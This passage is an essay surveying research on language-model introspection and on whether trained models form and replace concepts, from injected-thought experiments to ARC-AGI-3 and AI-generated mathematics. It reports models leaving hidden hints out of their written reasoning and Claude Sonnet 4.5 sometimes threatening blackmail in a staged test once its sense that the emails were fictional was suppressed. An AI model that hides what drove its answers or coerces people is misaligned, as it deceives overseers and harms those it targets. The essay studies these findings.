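A model can also describe habits it acquired in training. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, recounts an experiment by Betley and colleagues (2025), who fine-tuned models to make risky choices. When asked to describe their attitude to lotteries, these models answered "Risk-seeking". Models fine-tuned to write insecure code said their code was insecure.

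Plunkett and colleagues ran a more precise test. They trained GPT-4o and a smaller version of it to make choices using randomly chosen weights, such as caring three times as much about a flat's noise as about its size. The models then reported these weights accurately without seeing their earlier choices, and further training improved their reports.

This comes closer to concept access because the model represents a way of judging as its own. In the insecure-code case, it even describes its own code as insecure. But *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) points out that Plunkett's models may be reporting stored facts about themselves rather than observing what they are doing. A stored fact can still guide action, so this distinction matters more for a theory of introspection than for an agent. A greater limitation is that the model could describe its code as insecure because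 people had already written a great deal about insecure code, whereas a chemist of Stahl's school had no ready category for what was wrong with phlogiston.

### Knowing what one knows

Some models have an internal signal that distinguishes familiar names from unfamiliar ones. Lindsey describes earlier work with colleagues which found that the mechanism for recognizing an entity seemed to operate separately from the mechanisms that retrieve facts about it. A model could therefore treat a person as known because the name is familiar, without checking whether it can retrieve any facts about them.

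This is a self-model in a limited sense, since it represents the model's own knowledge and can help it decide whether to answer. It would probably not help a model notice that phlogiston does not exist, because familiarity depends on how much people wrote about a thing, and people can write a lot about something that isn't real. A model trained on chemistry books from before 1770 would have seen the word constantly, so its signal should mark phlogiston as very well known.

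Researchers can also test whether a model's confidence is calibrated, meaning, for example, that answers it gives a 70% probability are correct 70% of the time. Lindsey cites Kadavath and colleagues (2022), who found that larger models were reasonably calibrated when answer options were suitably presented, and that models could be trained to predict whether they could answer a question correctly. These are different skills, because a model may assign good probabilities to the next word and still predict poorly whether it can answer a question.

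Binder and colleagues measured how well Llama could predict the frequency of its own answers. If it named a cat 60% of the time, a bear 30% and a bat 10%, it should predict a 70% chance that the second character of its answer is "a". On a task of this kind, its probabilities were off by an average of 23.0 percentage points before training. Training on its own behaviour reduced this to 8.7, while training on another model's behaviour reduced it only to 21.3. The training examples contained only the most likely answers, so Llama must have got the frequencies of its other answers from somewhere else. These results are from models released by 2024 and don't establish how well calibrated the models of 2025 and 2026 are.

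Even perfect calibration would not rule out a mistaken concept. The coin learner in the previous section was perfectly calibrated because half the tosses came up heads, but it could not predict the alternating coin.

### Noticing an injected concept

The most direct experiments change a model's internal state and ask whether it notices. While a model processes text, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, its activations. To find a pattern for bread, Lindsey recorded a model's activations when someone asked it to talk about bread, then subtracted the average for other words. If h is the model's activation at a later moment and v is the bread pattern, injection replaces h with

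h′ = h + αv

where α sets the strength. Lindsey told the model that a researcher might inject a thought, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. He counted a success only if the model gave a coherent answer, named the concept correctly, and claimed to detect it before mentioning the word. This last condition prevented the model from working out the answer from its own output.

With the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time on 50 concepts. When Lindsey injected nothing, none of the released Claude models he tested, including Opus 4.1, claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials. Injection also did not make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no. In most failed trials, the model either noticed nothing or showed the concept's influence without recognising it. For example, after one injection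 it denied detecting a thought but added that the ocean remained calm.

Lindsey also ran a test that did not ask the model to introspect. He forced it to say an irrelevant word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to. The model normally apologised and said the word was an accident. If he had injected the pattern for "bread" before the word appeared, the model more often claimed that the word was intentional and invented a reason for it. Injecting the pattern afterwards had no such effect. The model apparently used its earlier internal state to judge whether it had meant to say the word.

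The invented reason shows why we should be cautious about the written reasoning discussed earlier, in which a model might appear to doubt one of its concepts. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes related experiments in which researchers hid hints about the answer in a prompt. Models used the hints but usually did not mention them in their written reasoning. A model can therefore write a sensible account of its thinking that leaves out what changed its answer.

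### Detecting that something is odd

Other researchers have reproduced Lindsey's basic result in open models, so it is unlikely to be peculiar to Claude. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) tested 821 concepts on two very large models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen claimed to detect an injection in 3.6% to 53.9% of trials, but it named the right concept in at most 13.9%. Neither model claimed to detect an injection when there was none, in 30 trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

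When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. Its wrong guesses were mostly common, concrete words, but they should have been related to the right answer if it had partly recognised what the researchers injected. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but don't reliably identify it. They also found that showing the models the concept word beforehand helped them name the concept much more than it helped them detect the injection.

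Other controls weaken the result somewhat. At one layer and strength where Qwen did well, injection also led it to claim in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and to agree in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were lower than its rate for detecting its own injection, so a tendency to affirm false claims doesn't account for the whole effect. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports a similar problem. Injection raised the probability of "yes" by up to 39.1 percentage points on questions about introspection and by up to 25.8 on difficult factual questions, and in some conditions the probability shifted more on the factual questions.

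Singh and colleagues tested whether the models were detecting injections or just anything odd. They added trials with no injection in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some topic. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's pattern, often labelled these trials as injections too. When asked to choose between a manipulated prompt, an injected thought and neither, the models could not reliably tell the two kinds of interference apart. Lindsey had found that Claude models could name an injected word and still copy out the text in the prompt, so they do distinguish injections from text in some circumstances, but his question told them which one to report.

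An agent could still use a general sense that something is odd as an early warning that its concepts don't fit. But it would lack the information to diagnose the problem, because an odd state may come from an odd world, a misleading prompt or a fault in the agent's own thinking. Astronomers had the same difficulty with Mercury. Singh and colleagues add that a simple program could report an injection whenever its activations became unusually large, and nobody would say it had thoughts about its own thoughts. Lindsey admits that he has only indirect evidence that models represent their own thoughts, as does *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026).

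The mechanism is at least more complicated than such a program. Macar and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), traced it in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. Some features respond to many kinds of disturbance and suppress other features that would otherwise make the model answer no. Naming the concept depends largely on different mechanisms in later layers.

The ability to detect injected thoughts appeared as a side effect of training, which supports the view that some self-monitoring can arise without anyone designing it. Before developers trained Gemma to act as an assistant, it reported detecting a thought in about 40% of trials, whether or not one had been injected. Macar and colleagues examined another model at several published stages of its training. They found that real detection appeared only after the model learned from pairs of better and worse answers,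 which could be about almost any subject.

Deliberate changes improved detection much more. Macar and colleagues suspected that training had taught Gemma to deny having thoughts, so they removed the internal pattern associated with refusing requests. At a fairly low injection strength, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false claims rose from 0% to 7.3%. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) also describes models trained to detect injections. These models recognised injected concepts they had not been trained on and made no false claims when nothing had been injected.

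*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) shows that a model can have an internal state without reliably reporting it. Injecting a pattern for pain changed a model's behaviour, and the pattern was still detectable at the point where the model formed its answer. Training could teach the model to name the state without error. Without that training, the model reported the state more often than in matched control trials in only one case, by 2.2 percentage points. If access to concepts works the same way, a model could rely on a mistaken concept for a long time without being able to say so, and developers might have to train that ability.

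### What a model can put into words

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which asks which of a model's internal representations it can report. Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in a layer's activations would affect the final layer, averaged over many positions in 1,000 prompts:

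J = average of ∂(final activations) / ∂(activations at this layer)

Researchers can score every word by multiplying a layer's activations by J and then applying the model's usual step for choosing words. A high score means the activations tend to make the model say that word at some point, not necessarily next. Gurnee and colleagues call the patterns for these words, and combinations of a few of them, the J-space.

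Gurnee and colleagues then tested whether the model used these patterns. In one prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appeared in the lens, though not in the prompt or the answer. When they replaced the spider pattern with the ant pattern, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Similar replacements redirected the answer on 70% of 50 such questions for Sonnet 4.5.

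The reportable part of a representation, the part inside the J-space, was small, typically 6% to 7% of the variation in a concept's pattern. But when the model had silently picked something from a category, such as a sport, replacing this part put the new word among its five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when everything else was replaced. The J-space patterns also let the model name most injected concepts, but Gurnee and colleagues had already supplied the claim that it had detected a thought, so this experiment did not test whether the model could notice an injected concept.

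When researchers gave the model Spanish passages and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space, it named the language as French. When they asked for a famous author in that language, it answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still noticed when someone had inserted a French sentence. The model can therefore detect something out of place without using the representation it would use to describe it. This agrees with the previous section's conclusion that an agent needs less self-knowledge to notice a failure than to diagnose one.

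The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens during all these tasks, even those where replacing it made no difference, so a word's appearance does not prove that the model is using it. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that "damn" and "failure" often appear when a model can't stop thinking about something it was told to ignore. The model seems to have access to errors in its own attempts at control, but researchers would have to change these patterns to find out whether they help it correct itself. The J-space clearly matters for harder reasoning in general. When researchers removed its most active contents, the model still spoke fluently and answered multiple-choice questions, but its performance on multi-step problems fell nearly to zero.

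Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to a global workspace, a proposed system in the brain that makes selected information available to many processes. They claim that the two function similarly, not that Claude has the brain's whole architecture, and they take no position on whether Claude has experiences. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, a commentary by the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), is not a fully independent check, because they discussed the work with Lindsey while the Anthropic researchers were still revising it, partly in response to their questions. *J-Space*, an outside explanation of the method, reproduces a small example on an open model.

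In its basic form, the lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single item in the model's vocabulary, which limits its use for studying ontology change. If a model had started to form the idea of oxygen before anyone named it, the lens might show nothing recognisable.

### Reporting a concept and judging it

Together, these experiments suggest that models have parts of concept access. Some can report that a concept is active, and some can describe a habit as their own. But reporting that phlogiston is active is different from judging that phlogiston doesn't fit the world, and none of these experiments tests the second ability. When a researcher injects "bread", for example, the concept is sound but in the wrong place. There is even less evidence that models have a concept theory. They can repeat what textbooks say about neural networks, but Lindsey notes that they can fail to describe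 correctly how they do a calculation.

In the nearest case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read emails that gave it a chance to blackmail an executive. The words "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens, and the model did not blackmail him. When researchers suppressed these and related patterns, it sometimes threatened to. Its judgment that the emails were staged evidently affected its behavior. But it was judging whether a story was true, using a concept of fiction that worked well.

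A better experiment would give two copies of a model different mistaken concepts that lead to the same predictions. Suppose researchers train one copy to sort stones by colour and the other to sort them by weight, and each learns to use its sorting to predict which stones dissolve in acid. All the dark stones are heavy and all the pale ones are light, so the two copies always agree. Whether a stone dissolves actually depends on where it formed, which correlated with colour and weight during training. The researchers then add stones from a new region, where that correlation fails, and both copies get 30% of their predictions wrong. They give each copy the same record of predictions and results and ask which concept, if any, it should stop using.

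The first copy should blame the division by colour, and the second the division by weight. Someone with only the record could not tell which concept each copy had used, so two correct answers would be evidence of access to something inside the models. In a second version, the stones behave as they did in training, but a faulty acid test produces the same number of errors at random. Both copies should then keep their concepts and suspect the test. A model that could only report its active concept would blame colour or weight in both versions, while one with concept access could tell when the concept was at fault.

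## Do trained models replace concepts that fail?

What models do matters as well as what they report, because a model might correctly identify the division by colour as the problem and still sort stones by colour, or switch to a better division without being able to identify what was wrong. In some experiments, the model receives a correction and only has to act on it. In others, it has to detect a failure by itself, keep a better concept once it has one, or invent a concept that nobody supplied.

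### Predicting orbits without gravity

In the early seventeenth century Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let astronomers predict their positions accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between bodies that also explained the tides and the fall of an apple. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns something like Newton's force.

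Researchers simulated ten million solar systems, each with a sun and up to ten planets, and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' next positions. On solar systems outside its training data, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

The researchers then fine-tuned the network on small sets of examples from related tasks. In Newton's mechanics, a planet's motion follows from the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies. A learner that relied on these quantities would give similar answers for two orbits in which they were nearly the same. The network often gave different answers for such orbits, and similar answers for orbits that had little in common.

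The clearest test used the force itself. Newton's law makes it proportional to the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance:

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network to predict this force in about 9,000 simulated systems, then used a program to search for a simple formula that matched the network's predictions. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which leaves out distance, although under Newton's law the force falls to a quarter when a planet's distance from its sun doubles. When they gave a simple learner the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law in all five samples, so neither the data nor the formula search caused the mismatch.

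Networks trained on the board game Othello had a similar weakness. Their preferred next move was almost always legal. But when Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned one to reconstruct the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places while getting the set of legal moves exactly right. The network had learned the distinctions its training rewarded but blurred many others.

These results favour Benson-Tilsen and Byrnes, who doubt that predicting data is enough to create the concepts behind it. Someone who expects more from scaling can reply that the network's predictions were nearly perfect, so nothing in its original training pushed it to replace whatever it used with gravity.

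That reply doesn't cover a smaller test on language models, which had certainly read about Newton. Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 450 positions of a planet orbiting a sun and the size of the force at ten of them, without telling the models what those ten numbers measured. The models had to fill in the other 440 numbers, and they mostly did badly. They already had the right concept but failed to recognise that it applied. However, the test covered only five solar systems, and all three models date from 2025.

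Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the orbit network's failure to how it received positions. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given every interval its own symbol. At the start of training, the network treated the symbols for neighbouring intervals as unrelated, so it had to learn which places were close together. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had recovered this layout only roughly, so it lacked the accurate distances it needed to use a law that depends on them.

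They therefore trained transformers on exact coordinates, with some noise to make the predictions more stable. Networks that could see 100 earlier positions still didn't represent the force precisely. Instead, they represented the shape of the ellipse. Networks that could see only two positions represented the force almost perfectly. A short calculation shows why two are enough:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

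The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line at the same speed. The rest is acceleration caused by the sun's pull, so a network given only two positions has to compute that pull. A network given a hundred can instead fit an ellipse and extend the orbit along it, which gave more accurate predictions.

So an ordinary transformer can form Newton's concept, which weakens Vafa and colleagues' result as evidence of a limit on networks. But Liu and colleagues limited the network's input to the recent past because they already knew that Newton's law is local in time. When the input covered a longer period, training favoured Kepler's ellipse, which suited the task. Probing the network's activations also showed only that they contain information about the force, whereas Vafa and colleagues had asked whether a network would use that information in a new task.

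### Telling an agent that its approach is failing

People can make an agent's task easier by telling it what is wrong. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents couldn't look up the findings, and researchers who had written the papers graded the agents' results.

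One question was about the personas language models adopt. The other was how to detect when new data no longer resemble the data a model was built for, which is itself a problem of noticing a mismatch. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing credit.

The models did all the engineering, surveyed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired crashed machines without help. But the researchers rejected both of the models' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought the experiments were poorly chosen, the writing was nearly impenetrable and the conclusions didn't follow from the evidence.

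The agents had started well, with hypotheses that resembled the authors' own early ideas, but they rejected these after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. In the detection project, the agent considered and dropped six approaches within fourteen hours. It had about 110 hours left, but it stopped trying new approaches and wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, objected that a few failed attempts can't support such a general conclusion.

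Each agent could also send its draft to an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds and raised many of the objections that the human graders raised later. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. They could have started a fresh copy of the model that knew nothing of the failed approach, but they rarely used one to start over.

So the agents accepted corrections to their claims but not to how they had set up the problem. Similarly, the student who programmed the falling apple rewrote her rule but kept the assumption behind it. Doubting more would not have been enough, because the agents also abandoned individual ideas too quickly. They needed to judge which of their assumptions to doubt, and an agent with limited time seems to need concept access to make that diagnosis.

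Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about the cause. Some blame a lack of creativity, others poor reasoning or a tendency to get stuck on an early conclusion. They also point out that language models do very well on much more technical tests but still miss some trick questions that require questioning the premise.

People who think a learning method is missing can cite this experiment as good support, because the agents did excellent engineering but did not find a better way to frame the question when their first attempts failed. A defender of scaling can reply that there were only two papers, and that the agents had to produce a paper and could not report that they had no answer. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will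 soon improve itself without limit. They repeated the detection project with GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own software for running agents, and saw nearly all the same failures. This makes it less likely that the software caused the failures, but the experiments came before GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026.

### Games without instructions

Psychologists have long used the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test to check whether someone notices that a rule has stopped working. A person sorts cards and is told only whether each choice was right. After she has learned to sort by colour, the examiner changes the rule to shape without telling her. She has to notice that her rule now fails and look for another. But the shapes were on the cards all along, so she only has to switch to another familiar way of dividing the cards, not create a new one.

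ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games from the ARC Prize Foundation, is harder because the player doesn't know in advance which features matter. The games come without instructions, so the player has to try actions, work out what they do, and discover what counts as winning. People can solve all of the games. The best AI score at the March launch was 0.50%, according to ARC Prize's paper, as revised in April 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up used for every company's models, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

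ARC Prize also reports that Astra did this by writing itself compact notes in a shorthand it made up for each game. In one game, it wrote a line telling itself to extend one mechanism to length 3, retract another to length 2, and then shorten the first to length 1. In a separate test, Astra could also write and run programs. In a maze-like game, it began with a program for finding its way, added rules for fighting guards, and then modelled moving patrols. It also wrote a program to compare its predictions with what happened.

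That last program is a model check, and Astra set it up for itself. This is good evidence that scaled machine learning can produce error access and use it to improve a model of an unfamiliar world. The progress since March also makes it unwise to infer from an older model's failures that its successors will fail.

It is less clear that any of the games requires a new concept. ARC Prize limits them to basic ideas that people share without special training. Its human baseline comes from about 500 members of the public, who were not selected for skill at puzzles. Each attempted about nine games in a 90-minute session. A game that such people can solve in ten minutes probably doesn't need a concept that takes years to create. The notes about lengths and rotations describe new combinations of familiar things, and Demski expected larger models to get better at combining what they had learned. ARC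 Prize says that the games, unlike much of the real world, have fixed rules and definite goals, and that it does not claim Astra is a general AI.

The scores also don't measure how often Astra replaced a wrong idea. In one set-up it used fewer actions than the typical human player on 96% of levels, but a player can finish quickly by guessing the rules correctly at once, without ever having to give up a failed concept.

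### Keeping what the model has worked out

Astra also scored 99.9% on the same games, but in a different set-up. This score was more widely repeated than the 62.7%. In the standard set-up, Astra carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other set-up, which ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* calls the Provider Adapter harness, preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next and condenses long conversations. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many people compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard set-up. The fair comparison is between Sol's 7.8% and Astra's 62.7%, since both models were using the standard set-up.

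Astra's two scores differ even though the model and the games are the same, which suggests that the software around the model matters. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% when the software preserved its state, well above its best result with notes alone. OpenAI had already made this argument about Sol in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard got past the first level, while Sol finished all six once the software retained its reasoning. Opus 5 is reported to score even higher, 99.95%, with the open-source toolkit Strands Agents, but that is the developers' own claim, based on their own set-up.

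In these games, models seem to fail partly because they lose what they have worked out. This supports the view that memory, or continual learning, would close much of the gap. But the reasoning in the Provider Adapter set-up is hidden, so outsiders can't see whether the model kept a revised concept or just an accurate record of what it had tried.

Written notes have had mixed results elsewhere. Kirgis and colleagues cite an experiment by the research group Epoch AI, in which Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could write down lessons from a complicated board game as they played it. After 30 attempts, they had not improved. The models could keep their notes, so probably they either hadn't written down the right lessons or didn't use them.

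Loss of memory doesn't fully explain the failed research projects either. A software fault forced the agent in the detection project to start a new session 14 times, and each time it lost some of what it had built up. The persona agent had to restart only five times, yet its project failed in the same ways. Two runs are too few to be conclusive, but they fit Benson-Tilsen's reply that filling one known gap may leave others.

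### Chess concepts that people could learn

A better test of invention is whether a network has formed a useful concept that people lacked. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became much stronger than any person. In 2023 Lisa Schut and her colleagues at Google DeepMind searched its internal activations for patterns that corresponded to its choice of plan. They kept the patterns that a weaker version of the network could learn from examples and that seemed to appear in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones.

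They then worked with four of the world's top grandmasters. Each player tried to solve positions that illustrated one of these patterns, studied AlphaZero's moves in similar positions, and then tried new positions. All four did better after the instruction. With so few players, practice alone might account for part of the gain, but the result suggests that the network had learned something that experts could recognise and use.

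This is some of the best evidence that training can create concepts without a theory of how to create them. AlphaZero couldn't have copied these concepts from people, and it couldn't represent any of them as a concept of its own that might be wrong, so it didn't need concept access. But it played many millions of games to learn them, as one might expect of a learner that can't diagnose its own concepts.

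Benson-Tilsen could answer that AlphaZero, like MuZero, learned a game with rules and a goal that people had set. A new plan in chess may also be a new combination of ideas grandmasters already use, such as giving up a piece for space. AlphaZero improved its concepts only during training, so the finished program could not revise them if the rules changed.

### Hundreds of proofs and the search for a new idea

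The case from mathematics is larger and less settled. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems and thought the model's results worth publishing for roughly 9% of them. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and special cases for another 27%. An average result took about three hours of computing at the level of ChatGPT Pro. In *New Math from OpenAI*, thezvi (2026) reports that most results came from a single prompt.

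Mathematicians had not yet checked most of this work. Some of the results come with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Leech and colleagues report that 42% have a complete Lean proof, while Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) counts 127 problems, or about 34%. Lean checks only that a proof establishes its formal statement, and when Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others.

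In September, OpenAI published a paper and a Lean proof that presented a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his team found that the Lean proof does not match the paper's argument. Hansen thinks the Lean code probably contains a different solution.

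Some of the results are extremely important if they hold up. One concerns the Riemann hypothesis, which says where a certain function can equal zero and has consequences for the distribution of prime numbers. Earlier mathematicians had excluded zeros only from a region that becomes thinner and thinner, whereas the proof by OpenAI's model, if correct, excludes them from a strip of fixed width. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026) reports that Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, thought a human who did this would win "an instant Fields Medal". He was judging the result's importance, though, and an important proof can still use familiar ideas.

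Scepticism was easier in August, before the release. Schneier had not yet seen an AI develop a substantial new conceptual framework to solve a problem. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers had pointed out that many of the famous results were counterexamples, which a model can find by guessing until one works. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* notes that he also credited models with proving difficult statements. Leech and colleagues count only 78 counterexamples among the 372 October results, or 21%. The others can't have come just from trying one object after another, so the search for counterexamples is now a much less convincing explanation for most of AI's success in mathematics.

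This still leaves open whether the proofs contain new concepts. OpenAI's model received each problem in terms that mathematicians had already chosen, but its solutions could still introduce new ones. Around 1830, Évariste Galois worked out which polynomial equations can be solved by radicals. The question was old, but his answer introduced the idea of a group, which mathematicians now use almost everywhere. People have to examine the model's proofs to find out whether they contain anything like this, because the number of problems solved doesn't show it.

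Mathematicians have had trouble understanding proofs from OpenAI's model. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. OpenAI released summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the results, so there is little record of any ideas it formed along the way. A proof could contain a concept that nobody has recognised, just as AlphaZero's network contained chess ideas before Schut and her colleagues extracted them.

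Some critics argue that the solutions have not opened any new field of mathematical understanding, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research*. After the Navier–Stokes announcement, 28 Fields medallists warned in an open letter that AI companies could close lines of inquiry without producing new techniques or questions. Benjamin Collas's *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) had already argued in August that machines produce theorems and proofs, while the real product of mathematics is human understanding. That is a good reason to worry about the field, but it doesn't settle whether machines create new concepts, because a machine could create one and use it successfully before any person understood it.

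On 26 October OpenAI announced more results, including a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjectured limit on how fast any algorithm can solve a certain problem. If the disproof is correct, the model has overturned a belief that most experts had long held. But the hypothesis and its denial use the same concepts of algorithm, problem and time, so even this would be a change of belief, not of ontology.

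A supporter of scaling can reasonably say that no model could solve so many hard problems without forming some useful concepts of its own, while a critic can say that great skill with existing concepts might be enough and that mathematicians had underestimated how far those concepts could go. Benson-Tilsen's criterion was whether mathematicians find a model's concepts as interesting as their own. Three weeks after the release, many of the leading mathematicians who met at the Royal Society in London were still complaining that they could barely read the papers.
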